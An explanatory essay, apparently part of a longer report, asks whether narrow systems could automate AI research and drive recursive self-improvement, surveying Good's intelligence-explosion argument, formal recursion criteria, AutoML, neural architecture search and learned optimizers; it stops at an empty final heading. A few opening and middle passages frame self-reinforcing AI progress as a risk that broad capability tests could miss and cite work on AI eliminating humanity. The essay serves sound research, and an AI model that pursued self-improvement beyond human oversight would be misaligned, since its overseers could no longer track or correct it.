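# Can AI research be automated by systems that lack general competence?

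## The question and the ideas it depends on

AI research is automated when machines, instead of people, do the work of improving AI systems. This work includes thinking up ideas, writing code, running experiments and drawing conclusions. Some of these machines have general competence, meaning they can handle many unrelated kinds of intellectual task, including ones they were not built for. The large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. Others are specialised systems, or "narrow AI", built or trained for a single kind of task. Specialised systems were already tuning models and designing neural networks before language models could write usable code. It is still unsettled whether specialised systems could also drive a loop in which AI keeps improving AI, or whether that takes general competence.

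General models lead in automated AI research in late 2026, and no specialised system covers as much of the work. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) cites an Anthropic essay reporting that, as of May, Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with 24 human experts at designing machine-learning experiments. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best expert attempts while using less than half as much computing for experiments.

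That lead doesn't settle the question, because the quickest way to do something need not be the only way. The answer matters in practice because, if general competence is unnecessary, self-reinforcing progress could begin in a system that does poorly on every broad test of ability, and anyone who relied on such tests would miss it. The engineer K. Eric Drexler holds a more hopeful view, that specialised tools could automate AI development with no general agent among them.

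### Networks, training and search

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. It turns an input, such as a photograph of a plant, into an output, such as the name of the species. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how bad the outputs are on example data. Engineers also measure the loss on validation data, which are examples held back from training, because a network can do well on photographs it has in effect memorised and badly on new ones.

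The architecture of a network is how many layers it has, how they connect and what operation each performs. The optimizer is the rule for changing the weights based on the measured loss. A simple optimizer works out which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, then moves the weight a small step in that direction. Hyperparameters are the settings that ordinary training does not change, such as the size of each step.

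Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it try actions, scoring the outcomes, and making it more likely to repeat what scored well. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that scores 1 for a stable grasp and 0 otherwise. Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates, alters some of them at random, scores the results, discards the worst and repeats. It works on anything a program can alter and score, including computer code.

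A language model is a neural network that learns from large collections of text to predict how a sequence continues. It then produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time (Sunehag, 2026, *From Grind to Grasp*). When used for research, it runs inside a harness, the code that controls its prompts, memory, tools and search.

A search over architectures, hyperparameters or optimizers has two nested loops. The inner loop solves a task, for instance by training the plant network. The outer loop changes how the inner loop solves the task, then runs it again. *Neural Architecture Search for Dense Prediction Tasks in Computer Vision* (2022) describes automated network design in this form, with weights that minimise the loss on the training data and an architecture that minimises the loss on the validation data, given those weights.

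### Five research jobs

Suppose a team wants the plant network to make fewer mistakes at the same running cost. The work divides into five jobs:

1. Choosing a problem. Somebody decided that fewer mistakes at equal cost was worth pursuing, and that some other goal could wait.
2. Defining the search space, the set of candidate designs or programs that a search may consider.
3. Proposing candidates from that space.
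4. Evaluating them. The evaluator is the automatic test that gives each candidate a score.
5. Interpreting the results, which means working out why the winner won, whether the gain is real and where to look next.

A system can be very good at one of these jobs and do none of the others. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018) sorts methods for designing networks by their search space, search strategy and way of estimating performance, which correspond to the middle three jobs. The search strategy picks an architecture from a space that people have already defined, and the performance estimate is a score. People choose the problem beforehand and interpret the winning architecture afterwards. Running the search more times would not reveal that its designers had chosen the wrong space.

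Systems built on language models also divide the work, though differently. The AI Scientist, a program that generates whole machine-learning papers, works within a subfield that its user specifies, and *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) finds that a person chooses the area in related systems too. The *TasteVal* experiments fixed the research problem in advance and had a separate coding agent write the code, so Opus 5.5's score reflects its skill at designing experiments and interpreting their outcomes, but not its skill at picking problems. *TastyBench*, a proposal for measuring research judgement, likewise separates choosing a problem from designing and analysing experiments.

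*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientists, reports that agents can often produce a piece of research before the field has a reliable way to judge it. New ideas are usually judged on their novelty, which has little to do with whether they will turn out to be right. Chen and colleagues add that better checking would solve only part of the problem, because somebody must first decide what is worth checking.

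### Two ways to outrun general competence

AI systems' ability to do AI research could exceed their general competence in two ways, which are easy to confuse. Specialised systems might do the research, such as a program that finds better neural networks but cannot summarise a page of text. Or the research might be done by a general model that is much better at research than at other tasks. Such a model could design experiments better than any expert but judge legal disputes poorly.

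Evidence for one possibility is not evidence for the other. If a program with no command of language finds good architectures, that doesn't show whether a language model's abilities rise together. And even a language model with uneven abilities has a breadth that no architecture search has, so its success at research wouldn't show that a narrow program could do the same.

Specialisation comes in four grades. The most specialised is search without learning, in which a program tries random hyperparameter settings or evolves candidates but does not get better at searching from one run to the next. The next grade is a network trained for one task. In the architecture search that Barret Zoph and Quoc Le published in 2017, a controller network learned only how to generate architectures, through reinforcement learning based on their validation accuracy.

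A language model tuned for research is broader. It first learns from text, and further training then specialises it for one job. LMPC, a robotics system that Luo and colleagues discuss, comes close to this grade. Its designers took a model that writes reward code (the code that scores a robot's behaviour) and trained it further on past teaching sessions, so that later teaching took fewer turns. The least specialised grade uses a general model without further training, but only to propose code, while a separate program scores the proposals and keeps the best.

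That last arrangement is hard to classify because, as Sunehag observes, any claim about what an AI system can do depends on the system boundary, meaning which parts one counts as the system. The whole workflow is a specialised system that takes in a scoring program and outputs code that scores well, but the model inside it has general competence. Success in such a workflow therefore shows that a research loop need not exercise general competence, but it doesn't show whether a model without that competence would have made good proposals.

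### Good's argument

The best-known argument about AI that improves AI comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In 1965 he imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine would design better machines than people can. Those machines would design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

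In Good's argument, the premise that the machine surpasses people at *every* intellectual activity serves only to guarantee that it is good at designing machines. The argument would work equally well for a machine that was superhuman at designing AI systems but hopeless at law, poetry and conversation, as long as each successor was a better designer than the one before. The design work also doesn't have to happen inside one program. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) interprets Good's idea as a feedback process in technological development, which can run through AI agents, people, automatic evaluators and computing infrastructure together. On this reading, general competence is sufficient for the feedback process, but Good gave no reason to think it is necessary.

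Still, a machine that is better at everything, as the premise assumes, differs from a specialised system in two ways. First, it can do all of machine design, whereas a program that is excellent at proposing network layouts does only one of the five jobs involved. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that changing one component need not improve a system's general research ability. Second, it matters outside the laboratory because it is also better at medicine and warfare. Growth in design skill alone has such effects only if the skill is used to build systems that have those other abilities.

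Thorstad criticizes this line of argument on other grounds. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he argues that the prospect of self-improving agents quickly becoming far more intelligent than people rests on growth assumptions that its defenders have not adequately supported. His objection concerns general intelligence. Substituting research skill does not answer it, and may make it harder to answer, since a narrow skill probably offers fewer ways to improve further.

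### A better product and a better improver

Recursive improvement is a loop in which each gain makes the system better at producing the next gain. A system that gets better at its task is easy to mistake for one that gets better at improving itself. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* uses AlphaGo Zero to introduce Good's idea. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program, learned the board game Go by playing against itself and within days could beat the earlier versions of AlphaGo. It became a far better player, but the procedure by which it learned from its games did not change.

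*ReSI* (2026) summarises a scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy that distinguishes self-modification, self-improvement within a fixed algorithm, and recursive self-improvement, in which each version of a program is better than the last at optimising later versions. AlphaGo Zero improved within a fixed algorithm. According to *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), most research agents do the same, making training or computation more efficient while "the efficiency of the research process producing them remains fixed".

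Sunehag calls a gain recursive when a system helps to build a successor for which the next improvement of similar size takes less work, or which gets a bigger improvement from the same resources. Recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue across a sequence of systems.

Luo and colleagues turn the idea into an experimental test. They distinguish the learner (the plant network, say), the learning procedure that trains it, and the improver, which revises the procedure. The improver may be a person, a fixed rule, a search or a trained model. Let F be a set of new failures, and let J(I(F)) be the score of a learner after training under the procedure that improver I devises in response to F. Call the improver I₀ before it has learned anything from earlier repairs and I₁ afterwards. The test has two parts:

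R1: J(I₁(F)) > J(I₀(F))

R2: J(I₂(F)) > J(I₁(F)) and J(I₂(F)) > J(I₂*(F))

I₂ is the result of I₁ revising itself using what it has learned, and I₂* is the result of I₁ revising itself without access to that knowledge. All comparisons use the same starting learner and budget. R1 requires that experience make the improver better at devising procedures. R2 requires that the acquired knowledge then make the improved improver better at improving itself.

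Automated network design in its usual forms does not meet this standard. The Zoph and Le controller learns, but it changes only the network, not the rules for collecting data, judging results and updating weights. The rule that trains the controller also stays as its designers wrote it. A fixed training rule does not by itself disqualify a system, since Luo and colleagues allow that an improver could satisfy R1 by learning from its own record of repairs, even if its training rule never changes. A program whose code changes every round satisfies neither part of the standard if a human designer supplies the changes.

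Some writers use the term more broadly. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) counts architecture search, automated hyperparameter tuning and AI-assisted chip design as weak recursive loops that are arguably already operating. This is partly right, since a faster chip speeds up the next round of research, including research on chips. But the program that designed the chip may be no better at designing chips in the next round, and people have to put the faster chip to use. The broader usage describes a laboratory that works faster with the help of its tools, whereas Good had the stricter sense in mind.

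Neither R1 nor R2 mentions breadth, so a specialised system could in principle pass both. Passing would not guarantee an explosion, because each gain might be smaller than the one before. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a condition for gains to grow from one development cycle to the next:

R = χa/σ > 1

In this formula, a is how strongly an improvement in AI research ability raises the productivity of later AI development, χ is the fraction of that benefit (between 0 and 1) that survives testing and integration into the next system, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. With invented values of a = 3 and σ = 2, R is 0.75 if half the benefit survives, and gains die away. If four fifths survives, R is 1.2 and gains compound. The model is equally capable in both cases, but the laboratory makes better use of its output in the second.

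The threshold therefore depends on how the loop is built, and a system can cross it without reaching any particular level of intelligence. In the basic model, spending more on computing speeds up progress without changing R, so fast progress does not prove recursion. This is a theoretical result, and Burtsev offers the numerical scenarios as illustrations, not forecasts. Still, it shows fairly well where the difficulty lies for specialised systems. Within a fixed research approach, σ rises as the remaining opportunities run out, and R eventually falls below 1 unless a new advance opens up more. For a specialised search, the opportunities are limited to the search space, which the search cannot enlarge unless someone has allowed it to change how that space is defined.

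## Automated model tuning and neural architecture search

Automated machine learning, or AutoML, is software that chooses and sets up a machine-learning model for a given dataset. Without it, an engineer picks a type of model, guesses some settings, trains the model, looks at the score and guesses again. AutoML covers everything from cleaning the data to designing the network. *Neural Architecture Search* treats the automated design of networks as one branch of AutoML and traces it back to the late 1980s.

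### Tuning as an optimization problem

Suppose a phone company wants to predict which customers will leave. Decision trees, a small neural network or an older statistical method might all work, and each has its own hyperparameters. A badly tuned network can lose to a well-tuned tree, so it makes sense to choose the method and its settings together. In 2013 the developers of a tool called Auto-WEKA wrote the two choices as a single problem:

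(A*, λ*) = argmin over A and λ of (1/K) Σᵢ L(A, λ, trainᵢ, validᵢ)

A is the learning method, λ its settings, and L the loss on validation data after training. The sum runs over K ways of splitting the data into a training part and a validation part, and the asterisks mark the method and settings with the lowest average loss. There is no formula for L, so testing a setting means training a model with it, which may take hours. A practical tuner must therefore try few settings or train most models only briefly.

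The simplest approach is to try settings at random and keep the best. This works better than one might expect. A fair test of any more sophisticated method compares it with a random baseline, meaning random draws with the same budget.

Bayesian optimization tries fewer settings by learning from earlier ones. After each trial, it updates a fast statistical model that predicts the loss at untried settings and the uncertainty of each prediction. It then tries the setting with the highest expected improvement, E[max(0, L_best − L(λ))], where L(λ) is the loss at setting λ and L_best is the lowest loss so far. If L_best is 0.20, a setting that is almost certain to give 0.19 has an expected improvement of about 0.01. A setting that is equally likely to give 0.14 or 0.30 is worse on average, but the optimizer prefers it because its expected improvement is half of 0.06, or 0.03. A popular variant,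 TPE, instead separates the settings that have scored well from those that have not, and tries new ones that resemble the first group more than the second.

Early stopping also saves computation by abandoning weak candidates partway through training. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, used ASHA, which draws candidates at random and trains each for one epoch (one pass through the data). The best quarter continue to four epochs, the best quarter of those to 16, and so on. With 256 candidates, this takes roughly 1,000 epochs in total, compared with more than 65,000 if every candidate were trained for 256 epochs. ASHA promotes a candidate as soon as it ranks high enough among those finished so far, so processors don't sit idle waiting for the rest.

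Early scores can be misleading. In a later experiment, Li and Talwalkar trained four networks, and the one with the lowest error after 100 epochs had the highest error after 600.

### AutoML tools and language-model agents

Auto-sklearn, which Matthias Feurer and colleagues released in 2015, applied Bayesian optimization to the joint problem. It started from settings that had worked on similar datasets and combined several resulting models into an ensemble. It won the first phase of the international ChaLearn AutoML challenge. Amazon's AutoGluon (2020) relies less on search and more on combining models. It trains many different models and feeds the predictions of some into others. In two competitions on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, AutoGluon beat 99% of the human entrants after four hours of training.

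AutoGluon did less well across a larger set of contests than in those two. On 16 Kaggle competitions in *AgentGA* (2026), it beat 57.9% of human entrants on average. AIDE, a language-model agent that writes and revises its own training programs, beat 57.6%. The AgentGA system, which adds an evolutionary search to such agents, beat 71.1%. AutoGluon still ranked above AgentGA in 5 of the 16 contests, and a few very poor results pulled AutoGluon's average down.

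Agents have improved quickly at this kind of work. In 2025, *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* raised the share of contests where an agent won a medal from 39.6% to 47.7% on the easier part of MLE-Bench, a collection of past Kaggle competitions. By February 2026, the top entry on the *MLE-Bench* leaderboard, which combined Claude, GPT and Gemini models, had reached 90.9% on the same part and 77.8% overall, although the leaderboard flags it for known leakage. A month later, according to NVIDIA's *Winning a Kaggle Competition with Generative AI–Assisted Coding*, three language-model agents ran 850 experiments and helped win a live contest.

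AutoML falls further behind when the data need interpreting. In *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler*, Chen, Zeng and Barros (2026) gave agents two hours to build a program that predicts the health of machines, such as the remaining life of a bearing, then tested it on machines or operating conditions the agent had not seen. Across 24 datasets, the best agent, GPT-6 Astra, scored 43 and AutoML scored less than half that, on a scale where 0 means no better than a simple baseline and 100 means no errors.

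To find the source of the agent's lead, the experimenters had other agents carry out its written plans. Agents following plans it wrote after working with the data scored 6 to 13 points higher than agents following a weaker agent's plans. When it wrote plans from the task description alone, the difference was only about 1.5 points. Most of its advantage therefore came from what it learned by examining the data and trying things out, which conventional AutoML does little of.

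Background knowledge can also help. In *TabFM-Auto*, Fu, Su and colleagues (2026) paired language-model agents with TabFM, a network that makes predictions from tables but cannot read column names. In a dataset on aircraft wing noise, an agent used the column names to work out which physical quantities the columns represented, then added standard ratios from acoustics. The error fell from 1.073 to 0.888. Over 51 datasets, on a rating scale like the one used for chess players, AutoGluon 1.5 scored 1668, TabFM alone 1785 and the best pairing 2013. The specialised network therefore beat AutoGluon by 117 points without an agent, and adding an agent raised the score by up to another 228.

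Inside a fixed search space, however, the older methods still perform well. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compares nine methods, each given 24 hours to tune a small language model. With 14 hyperparameters to set, the classical method TPE reduced the model's score from 0.991 to 0.9768 bits per byte of text, where lower is better. Several methods that relied on a language model did worse than random search.

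The language models kept proposing settings that exhausted the computer's memory. Two versions of one method crashed in 48% and 61% of trials, compared with 56% for random search and 11% for TPE, even though the language model had the full record of earlier crashes. An agent that could rewrite the training code did better. With Claude Opus 4.6 it reached 0.9770 (lower is better), which is level with TPE given how much the results varied between runs. The best result, 0.9739, came from a hybrid in which a classical optimizer passes its running estimates to Opus 4.6, which can override some of the optimizer's proposals. A hybrid with a tiny language model reached 0.9766, so a model with very little general competence was nearly as useful for this narrow task.

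In *Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning* (Sergazinov, Chistyakov and colleagues, 2026), a language-model agent wrote alternative versions of each part of a prediction model, such as its preprocessing and its optimizer, without seeing any of the target datasets. TPE, a standard search algorithm, then chose among the combinations for each dataset. On four datasets, this beat ordinary tuning by 1.3% and cost $10 per model. An agent that ran the whole tuning loop itself did 0.1% worse than ordinary tuning and cost $20 to $50 per dataset.

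The average gain over 45 datasets was only 0.6%, and one model, whose developers had already tuned its search space carefully, did not benefit when tuned on its own. The general model was more useful for choosing the search space than for searching it.

### A network that designs networks

Tuning picks values for settings that somebody has listed, while architecture search designs the network itself. Interest in it took off when Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, introduced their controller network. (The conference version appeared in 2017.) Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and went as follows:

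1. The controller writes a design as a sequence of choices. For each layer it picks the height, width and number of the filters (small pattern detectors that slide across the image), and which earlier layers supply the input.
2. A program builds this "child" network and trains it on 45,000 photographs.
3. The program measures the child's accuracy on another 5,000 photographs.
4. The cube of that accuracy becomes the controller's reward, and an update makes the choices in successful designs more likely.
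5. The cycle repeats, with 800 children in training at any time, until the controller has tried 12,800 designs.

The update in step 4 moves the controller's weights θ in the direction

(1/m) Σₖ (Rₖ − b) Σₜ ∇ log P(aₜ | earlier choices; θ)

Here m is the number of designs in the batch, Rₖ is the reward of design k, b is a running average of past rewards, and P is the probability the controller gave choice aₜ. A design that beats the average makes every choice in it more likely, including choices that had nothing to do with its success. The method needs many designs partly to distinguish useful choices from those that happened to appear in successful designs.

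The best result was an error rate of 3.65% on the test photographs, compared with 3.74% for a similar hand-designed network and 3.46% for another version of that network. The search alone reached 4.47%, and Zoph and Le then lowered this to 3.65% by adding 40 filters to every layer of its best design.

*AutoML* (2019), a survey, reports that the search used 800 graphics processors (GPUs) for 28 days. That is 22,400 GPU-days, or about 61 years on a single GPU.

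Zoph and Le also searched for a recurrent cell, the repeating unit of a network that reads text one word at a time and carries a memory forward. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text, their cell reached a perplexity of 62.4, compared with the previous best of 66.0. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. The cell also outperformed the LSTM, the usual hand-designed cell.

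The controller was made of LSTM cells, so the search had found a better version of one of its own components. Zoph and Le did not report building a new controller with it. Doing so would have fed the search's result back into the search, but it would probably have gained little, because almost all the computing went into training the child networks.

### Cheaper searches

Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, then narrowed the search by having the controller design only a building block, or cell, and stacking copies of it to make a full network. The researchers fixed the overall layout by hand and supplied 13 operations that were common in the literature. The search took 500 GPUs four days, or 2,000 GPU-days. It used only CIFAR-10, but the gain transferred to ImageNet, a much larger collection, where a network made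 from the cell classified 82.7% of images correctly. That was 1.2 points better than the best published hand-designed network, with 28% less computation.

A Google team then replaced the reinforcement-learning controller with evolutionary search. Their system, AmoebaNet, discards the oldest design in the population instead of the worst. According to *Searching for A Robust Neural Architecture in Four GPU Hours* (2019), the search for one version used 450 GPUs for seven days. That version matched the 26.0% error of Zoph and colleagues' best cell when both were small enough for mobile devices, but finding it took at least as much computation.

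Most of the computation went into training every candidate from scratch, and the trained weights were then thrown away. Pham, Guan and colleagues avoided this in *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (2018) with a system called ENAS, which builds one large network containing every permitted design (*A Comprehensive Survey of Neural Architecture Search*, 2020). Two designs that use the same operation in the same place share its weights, so training one partly trains the other. Pham and colleagues reported a 1,000-fold reduction in computation and an error of 2.89% on CIFAR-10.

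However, sharing weights makes the evaluation of designs less reliable. *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) points out that the shared weights are a compromise among many designs, so no design gets the weights that suit it best. A design that scores well in the shared network may not be the best when trained alone.

DARTS, which Hanxiao Liu and colleagues published in 2019, removed the separate controller. While the search runs, each connection in the network computes a blend of all the permitted operations:

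output = Σₒ wₒ · o(x)

The weights wₒ are positive and add up to 1. Because the blend changes smoothly with them, ordinary training can adjust them too. DARTS alternates between improving the network's weights on training data and improving the blend on validation data. At the end it keeps only the operations with the largest wₒ. A full CIFAR-10 search, including a comparison of four separate runs, took about five GPU-days.

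### Li and Talwalkar's random baseline

By 2019 the search methods had become complicated, and few papers had checked whether the added complexity helped. Pham and colleagues had compared ENAS with a single random design. The DARTS team had tried 8 random designs on Penn Treebank and 24 on CIFAR-10. Li and Talwalkar gave random search a fairer test. They gave it about as much computing as DARTS and used ASHA to stop weak candidates early, which let them try more than 300 designs on Penn Treebank and more than 700 on CIFAR-10.

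The best random design reached 2.85% error on CIFAR-10, compared with the published 2.89% for ENAS. On Penn Treebank its perplexity was 56.4, compared with the 56.3 that Li and Talwalkar cite for ENAS (the ENAS abstract gives 55.8). The 2.85% was the best of ten training runs of the same design, which averaged 3.03%. ENAS's 2.89% was also a best result rather than an average.

DARTS still beat this baseline. Its average error was 2.76% in the original paper and 2.78% when Li and Talwalkar reran it, and its perplexity was 55.7 and 55.9, respectively. The learned search helped, but much less than earlier comparisons had suggested.

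Another experiment combined random search with shared weights. It trained the shared network on randomly drawn designs, used that network to score thousands more, and retrained the most promising from scratch.

| Search | Method | GPU-days | CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet-A | reinforcement learning over cells | 2,000 | 2.65% |
| AmoebaNet-B | evolution | 3,150 | 2.55% |
| ENAS | reinforcement learning, shared weights | 0.5 for one run | 2.89% (best) |
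| DARTS | gradients, shared weights | 5 | 2.76% |
| Random search | early stopping | 9 | 3.03% (best 2.85%) |
| Random search | shared weights | 9.7 | 2.85% (best 2.71%) |

These are the figures that Li and Talwalkar list. Errors are averages except where marked, and the costs come from different processors.

On Penn Treebank, random search with shared weights reached a perplexity of 55.5, slightly better than DARTS. A second run with different random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices) got a worse 56.5, so the ranking of the leading methods depended partly on luck. A hand-designed model beat them all with 54.4. Li and Talwalkar concluded that the elaborate parts of ENAS and DARTS might not be necessary, since random search with shared weights did nearly as well.

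Li and Talwalkar also examined 12 papers that had introduced new search methods at leading conferences since 2018. To reproduce a result exactly, another researcher needs the search code, the code that evaluates the final network, a record of any extra tuning and the random seeds. None of the 12 papers had published its seeds, and five had released no code. When Li and Talwalkar retrained ENAS's published Penn Treebank design, they could not match its reported score.

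Random search probably did well because the search spaces were good. In Zoph and Le's original experiment on text, the controller clearly beat random search. When Zoph and colleagues switched to searching for cells, random search was only slightly worse than the controller, which they took as a sign that the new space was well constructed. The more knowledge people put into the space, the less a search can add. Simple random baselines have since also matched some systems that use language models to evolve code.

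### What reached practice

The clearest success was in image recognition. In Mingxing Tan and Quoc Le's EfficientNet (2019), an automated search supplied only the small starting network. Tan and Le then enlarged it with their own rule, which increases the depth, width and image resolution together in fixed proportions. The largest version classified 84.3% of ImageNet pictures correctly with about an eighth as many weights as the previous best network, and engineers used the EfficientNet models widely.

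The design that mattered most for AI, the transformer, came from people. Ashish Vaswani and seven co-authors, most of them at Google, introduced it in June 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need*, and it is now the architecture behind nearly all large language models. In place of the recurrent memory that networks for text had relied on, they used attention, an operation that lets each word draw directly on any other word in the passage. People had also invented attention, a few years earlier, to improve machine translation.

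Zoph and Le's search could not have found the transformer, however long it ran. Its space for text contained about 6 × 10¹⁶ designs, but all were recurrent cells, which combine the current word with a memory of the previous step. The transformer has no such memory. *Neural Architecture Search* describes the same limitation more generally, noting that most popular search spaces borrow heavily from the best hand-made designs of their day. A larger space built from simpler parts can include more unexpected designs, but it takes longer to search and good designs are harder to find. AutoML-Zero later took this approach to an extreme, with a space of basic mathematical operations.

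Once the transformer existed, automated searches could refine it. The Evolved Transformer (David So and colleagues, 2019) started an evolutionary search from the hand-designed transformer and matched its translation quality with 37.6% fewer weights. Large language models nevertheless kept using the older design.

Primer (2021), from an overlapping team, searched over small programs and found two simple changes that cut the compute needed to train a moderately sized language model by about three quarters. One was to square the output of ReLU, a common operation. This change did spread to other models, including NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 models and nanochat, the small language model that Ferreira and colleagues tuned.

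Newer searches often start from a trained language model, which takes much less compute than training every candidate from scratch. NVIDIA's Jet-Nemotron (2025) keeps part of a trained model fixed and searches for the layers where full attention, which is slow on long texts, helps enough to justify the slowdown. It uses a faster kind of attention in the other layers. The resulting small model matched the accuracy of similar models and generated text up to 53 times as fast. People set the order of the search and designed the new replacement layer.

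ASI-Arch (2025) used language models for more of the work. Its agents proposed, coded and tested 1,773 designs for faster kinds of attention, and its developers counted 106 of them as state of the art. The paper's title, *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, is hard to justify because the test networks were small, and gains at that size may not transfer to the networks that companies deploy.

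### Which of the five jobs were automated

The classical systems automated only two of the five research jobs, proposing candidates and evaluating them. Language-model agents have begun to do more. In Sergazinov and colleagues' experiment, the agent filled in much of the search space, although people still decided which parts of the model it could vary. The agents that predicted machine health revised their designs after studying the data. In both cases, a general-purpose model did the additional work.

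Between 2016 and 2019, the compute needed to find a good network for CIFAR-10 fell from 22,400 GPU-days to about five. Faster processors account for some of this drop, but most of it came from better search methods, which is the kind of gain that recursive improvement needs. Researchers made these gains by deciding to search for cells, share weights and blend operations, ideas that were not in any search space of the time.

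## Learned optimizers, and the attempt to make them train themselves

An optimizer is a better candidate for recursive improvement than Zoph and Le's controller. It only trains networks, and a learned optimizer is itself a network that has to be trained. A good enough one could train its own successor, and that successor, if better, could train the next one. The loop would need no language and no knowledge of anything except training. Luke Metz and colleagues at Google tried to build this loop three times between 2020 and 2022.

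### How a network replaces the update rule

Gradient descent, the simplest hand-written rule, changes a model's weights φ at each step t:

φₜ₊₁ = φₜ − α gₜ

The gradient gₜ measures how steeply the loss rises as each weight increases, and the learning rate α sets the step size. Adam, a 2014 rule that became the standard choice, also keeps running averages of each weight's recent gradients and of their squares. It divides the first average by the square root of the second, so a weight whose gradients are small but consistent still moves at a reasonable pace. AdamW, a version of Adam, also shrinks the weights slightly at every step.

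A learned optimizer replaces the formula with a small network U, which has weights θ of its own:

φₜ₊₁ = φₜ − U(gₜ, …; θ)

The dots stand for other inputs, such as the weight's current value, averages of its past gradients, or the fraction of training completed. Most designs apply the same small network to each weight separately, so an optimizer trained on small models can also run on large ones.

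*Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues, 2020) used a network that outputs two numbers for each weight, a and b, and then adds eᵃ × b to the weight. If a weight is 0.5 and its gradient is 0.2, gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 would move the weight to 0.498. If the learned network outputs a = −6 and b = −0.8, the change is 0.00248 × −0.8, or about −0.00198, which moves the weight to 0.49802, nearly the same value. But if the running averages showed that the gradient kept changing sign, the network might output a = −8 instead, and the weight would move by only 0.00027, without an engineer having to write a rule for when to take smaller steps.

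Meta-training finds a good θ by practising on many small training problems. It has the same two nested loops as architecture search:

Outer: θ* = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(φ_N)]

Inner: φₜ₊₁ = φₜ − U(gₜ, …; θ), for t = 0, …, N − 1

Here ℓ is the loss on a practice task, φ_N is the model's weights after N steps, and E averages over the tasks.

The outer loop needs an update rule for θ. This rule, the meta-optimizer, has nearly always been Adam. A learned optimizer trains itself when it replaces Adam as the meta-optimizer.

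### Why meta-training over long runs is unstable

An early step in a training run affects every later one. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, worked this out for the simplest case, in which the learning rate α is the only thing to learn. After N steps, the final loss changes with α at the rate

dℓ(φ_N)/dα = −g_N · Σᵢ [Πⱼ (I − αHⱼ)] gᵢ

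The sum runs over all steps i from 0 to N − 1, and the product over the steps j that come after i. Hⱼ is the matrix of second derivatives at step j, which describes how the loss surface curves, and I is the identity matrix. The effect of step i is therefore multiplied by one factor (I − αHⱼ) for each later step. If every factor stretches the same direction by 1%, the effect of the first step in that direction grows by a factor of about 21,000 over 1,000 steps and about 10⁴³ over 10,000 steps.

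With numbers that large, a tiny change to the optimizer can greatly change the result of training. Metz and colleagues demonstrated this by training a small network with Adam for 40 steps at each of 100 learning rates between 0.1469 and 0.1484. The runs started out alike but produced drastically different networks.

Engineers can keep the numbers manageable by cutting each run into short windows and computing a separate gradient for each, but this biases the result. Metz and colleagues started Adam near its best learning rate on a set of handwritten digits, then let meta-training adjust the rate. Short windows lowered the rate and made the outcome worse, while long windows raised it and improved the outcome.

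Evolution strategies avoid the long product. They nudge θ at random, train one model with the nudge and another with its opposite, and compare the results:

gradient estimate = (1 / 2σ²P) Σᵢ εᵢ [L(θ + εᵢ) − L(θ − εᵢ)]

Here εᵢ is one of P random nudges to θ, σ is their typical size, and L is the loss that meta-training tries to lower. If the run with +ε ends at a loss of 0.40 and the run with −ε at 0.44, the meta-optimizer moves θ towards +ε. Averaging over nudges smooths out the sudden jumps, but every comparison requires two training runs. The 2019 optimizer combined this estimate with the ordinary gradient, weighting each by its reliability. It was faster than Adam in elapsed time, but only on the kind of small image network used in its meta-training.

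### VeLO

In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) tried to produce a general-purpose optimizer by training it on far more tasks. Their optimizer, also called VeLO, has two levels of networks. For each block of a model's weights, a recurrent network takes in summary statistics and the current loss, then generates the weights of a tiny second network, which computes the individual updates. The tasks included training image classifiers, language models and even small learned optimizers.

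Meta-training ran for about four weeks on up to 4,000 of Google's TPU chips and used about 4,000 TPU-months. That is roughly ten times the computing used to train the language model GPT-3, according to *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026).

VeLO beat Adam on all 83 small test tasks, even though Adam used the best learning rate for each task and VeLO had no tuning. On about half of the tasks, Adam needed more than four times as many steps as VeLO to reach the same training loss, and on 14% it needed more than 16 times as many. VeLO also beat NAdamW, a variant of Adam, on over 85% of the tasks, even after NAdamW had 1,000 tuning trials per task. These speedups are measured in steps, but VeLO needs more computation per step than Adam and about twice the memory.

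The test tasks resembled the practice tasks, and VeLO did worse on tasks that were less similar. It fell behind on models with more than about 500 million parameters. On a language model with 8 billion parameters, it was unstable and did worse than an untuned hand-designed optimizer. It also became unreliable in runs longer than 200,000 steps. On a network that predicts the energies of crystals, it was far ahead of the tuned baseline up to about 150,000 steps, but runs of 200,000 or more ended up worse than shorter ones. In one reinforcement-learning test, a simulated four-legged robot trained with VeLO learned only to stand still.

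People were closely involved in VeLO's meta-training. The hand-designed optimizer Adam updated its weights, and the researchers changed the batch size, learning rate and mix of tasks during the run. At one point they noticed some test runs diverging and went back to an earlier checkpoint. They call the process "relatively ad-hoc and not easily replicated".

### The independent test

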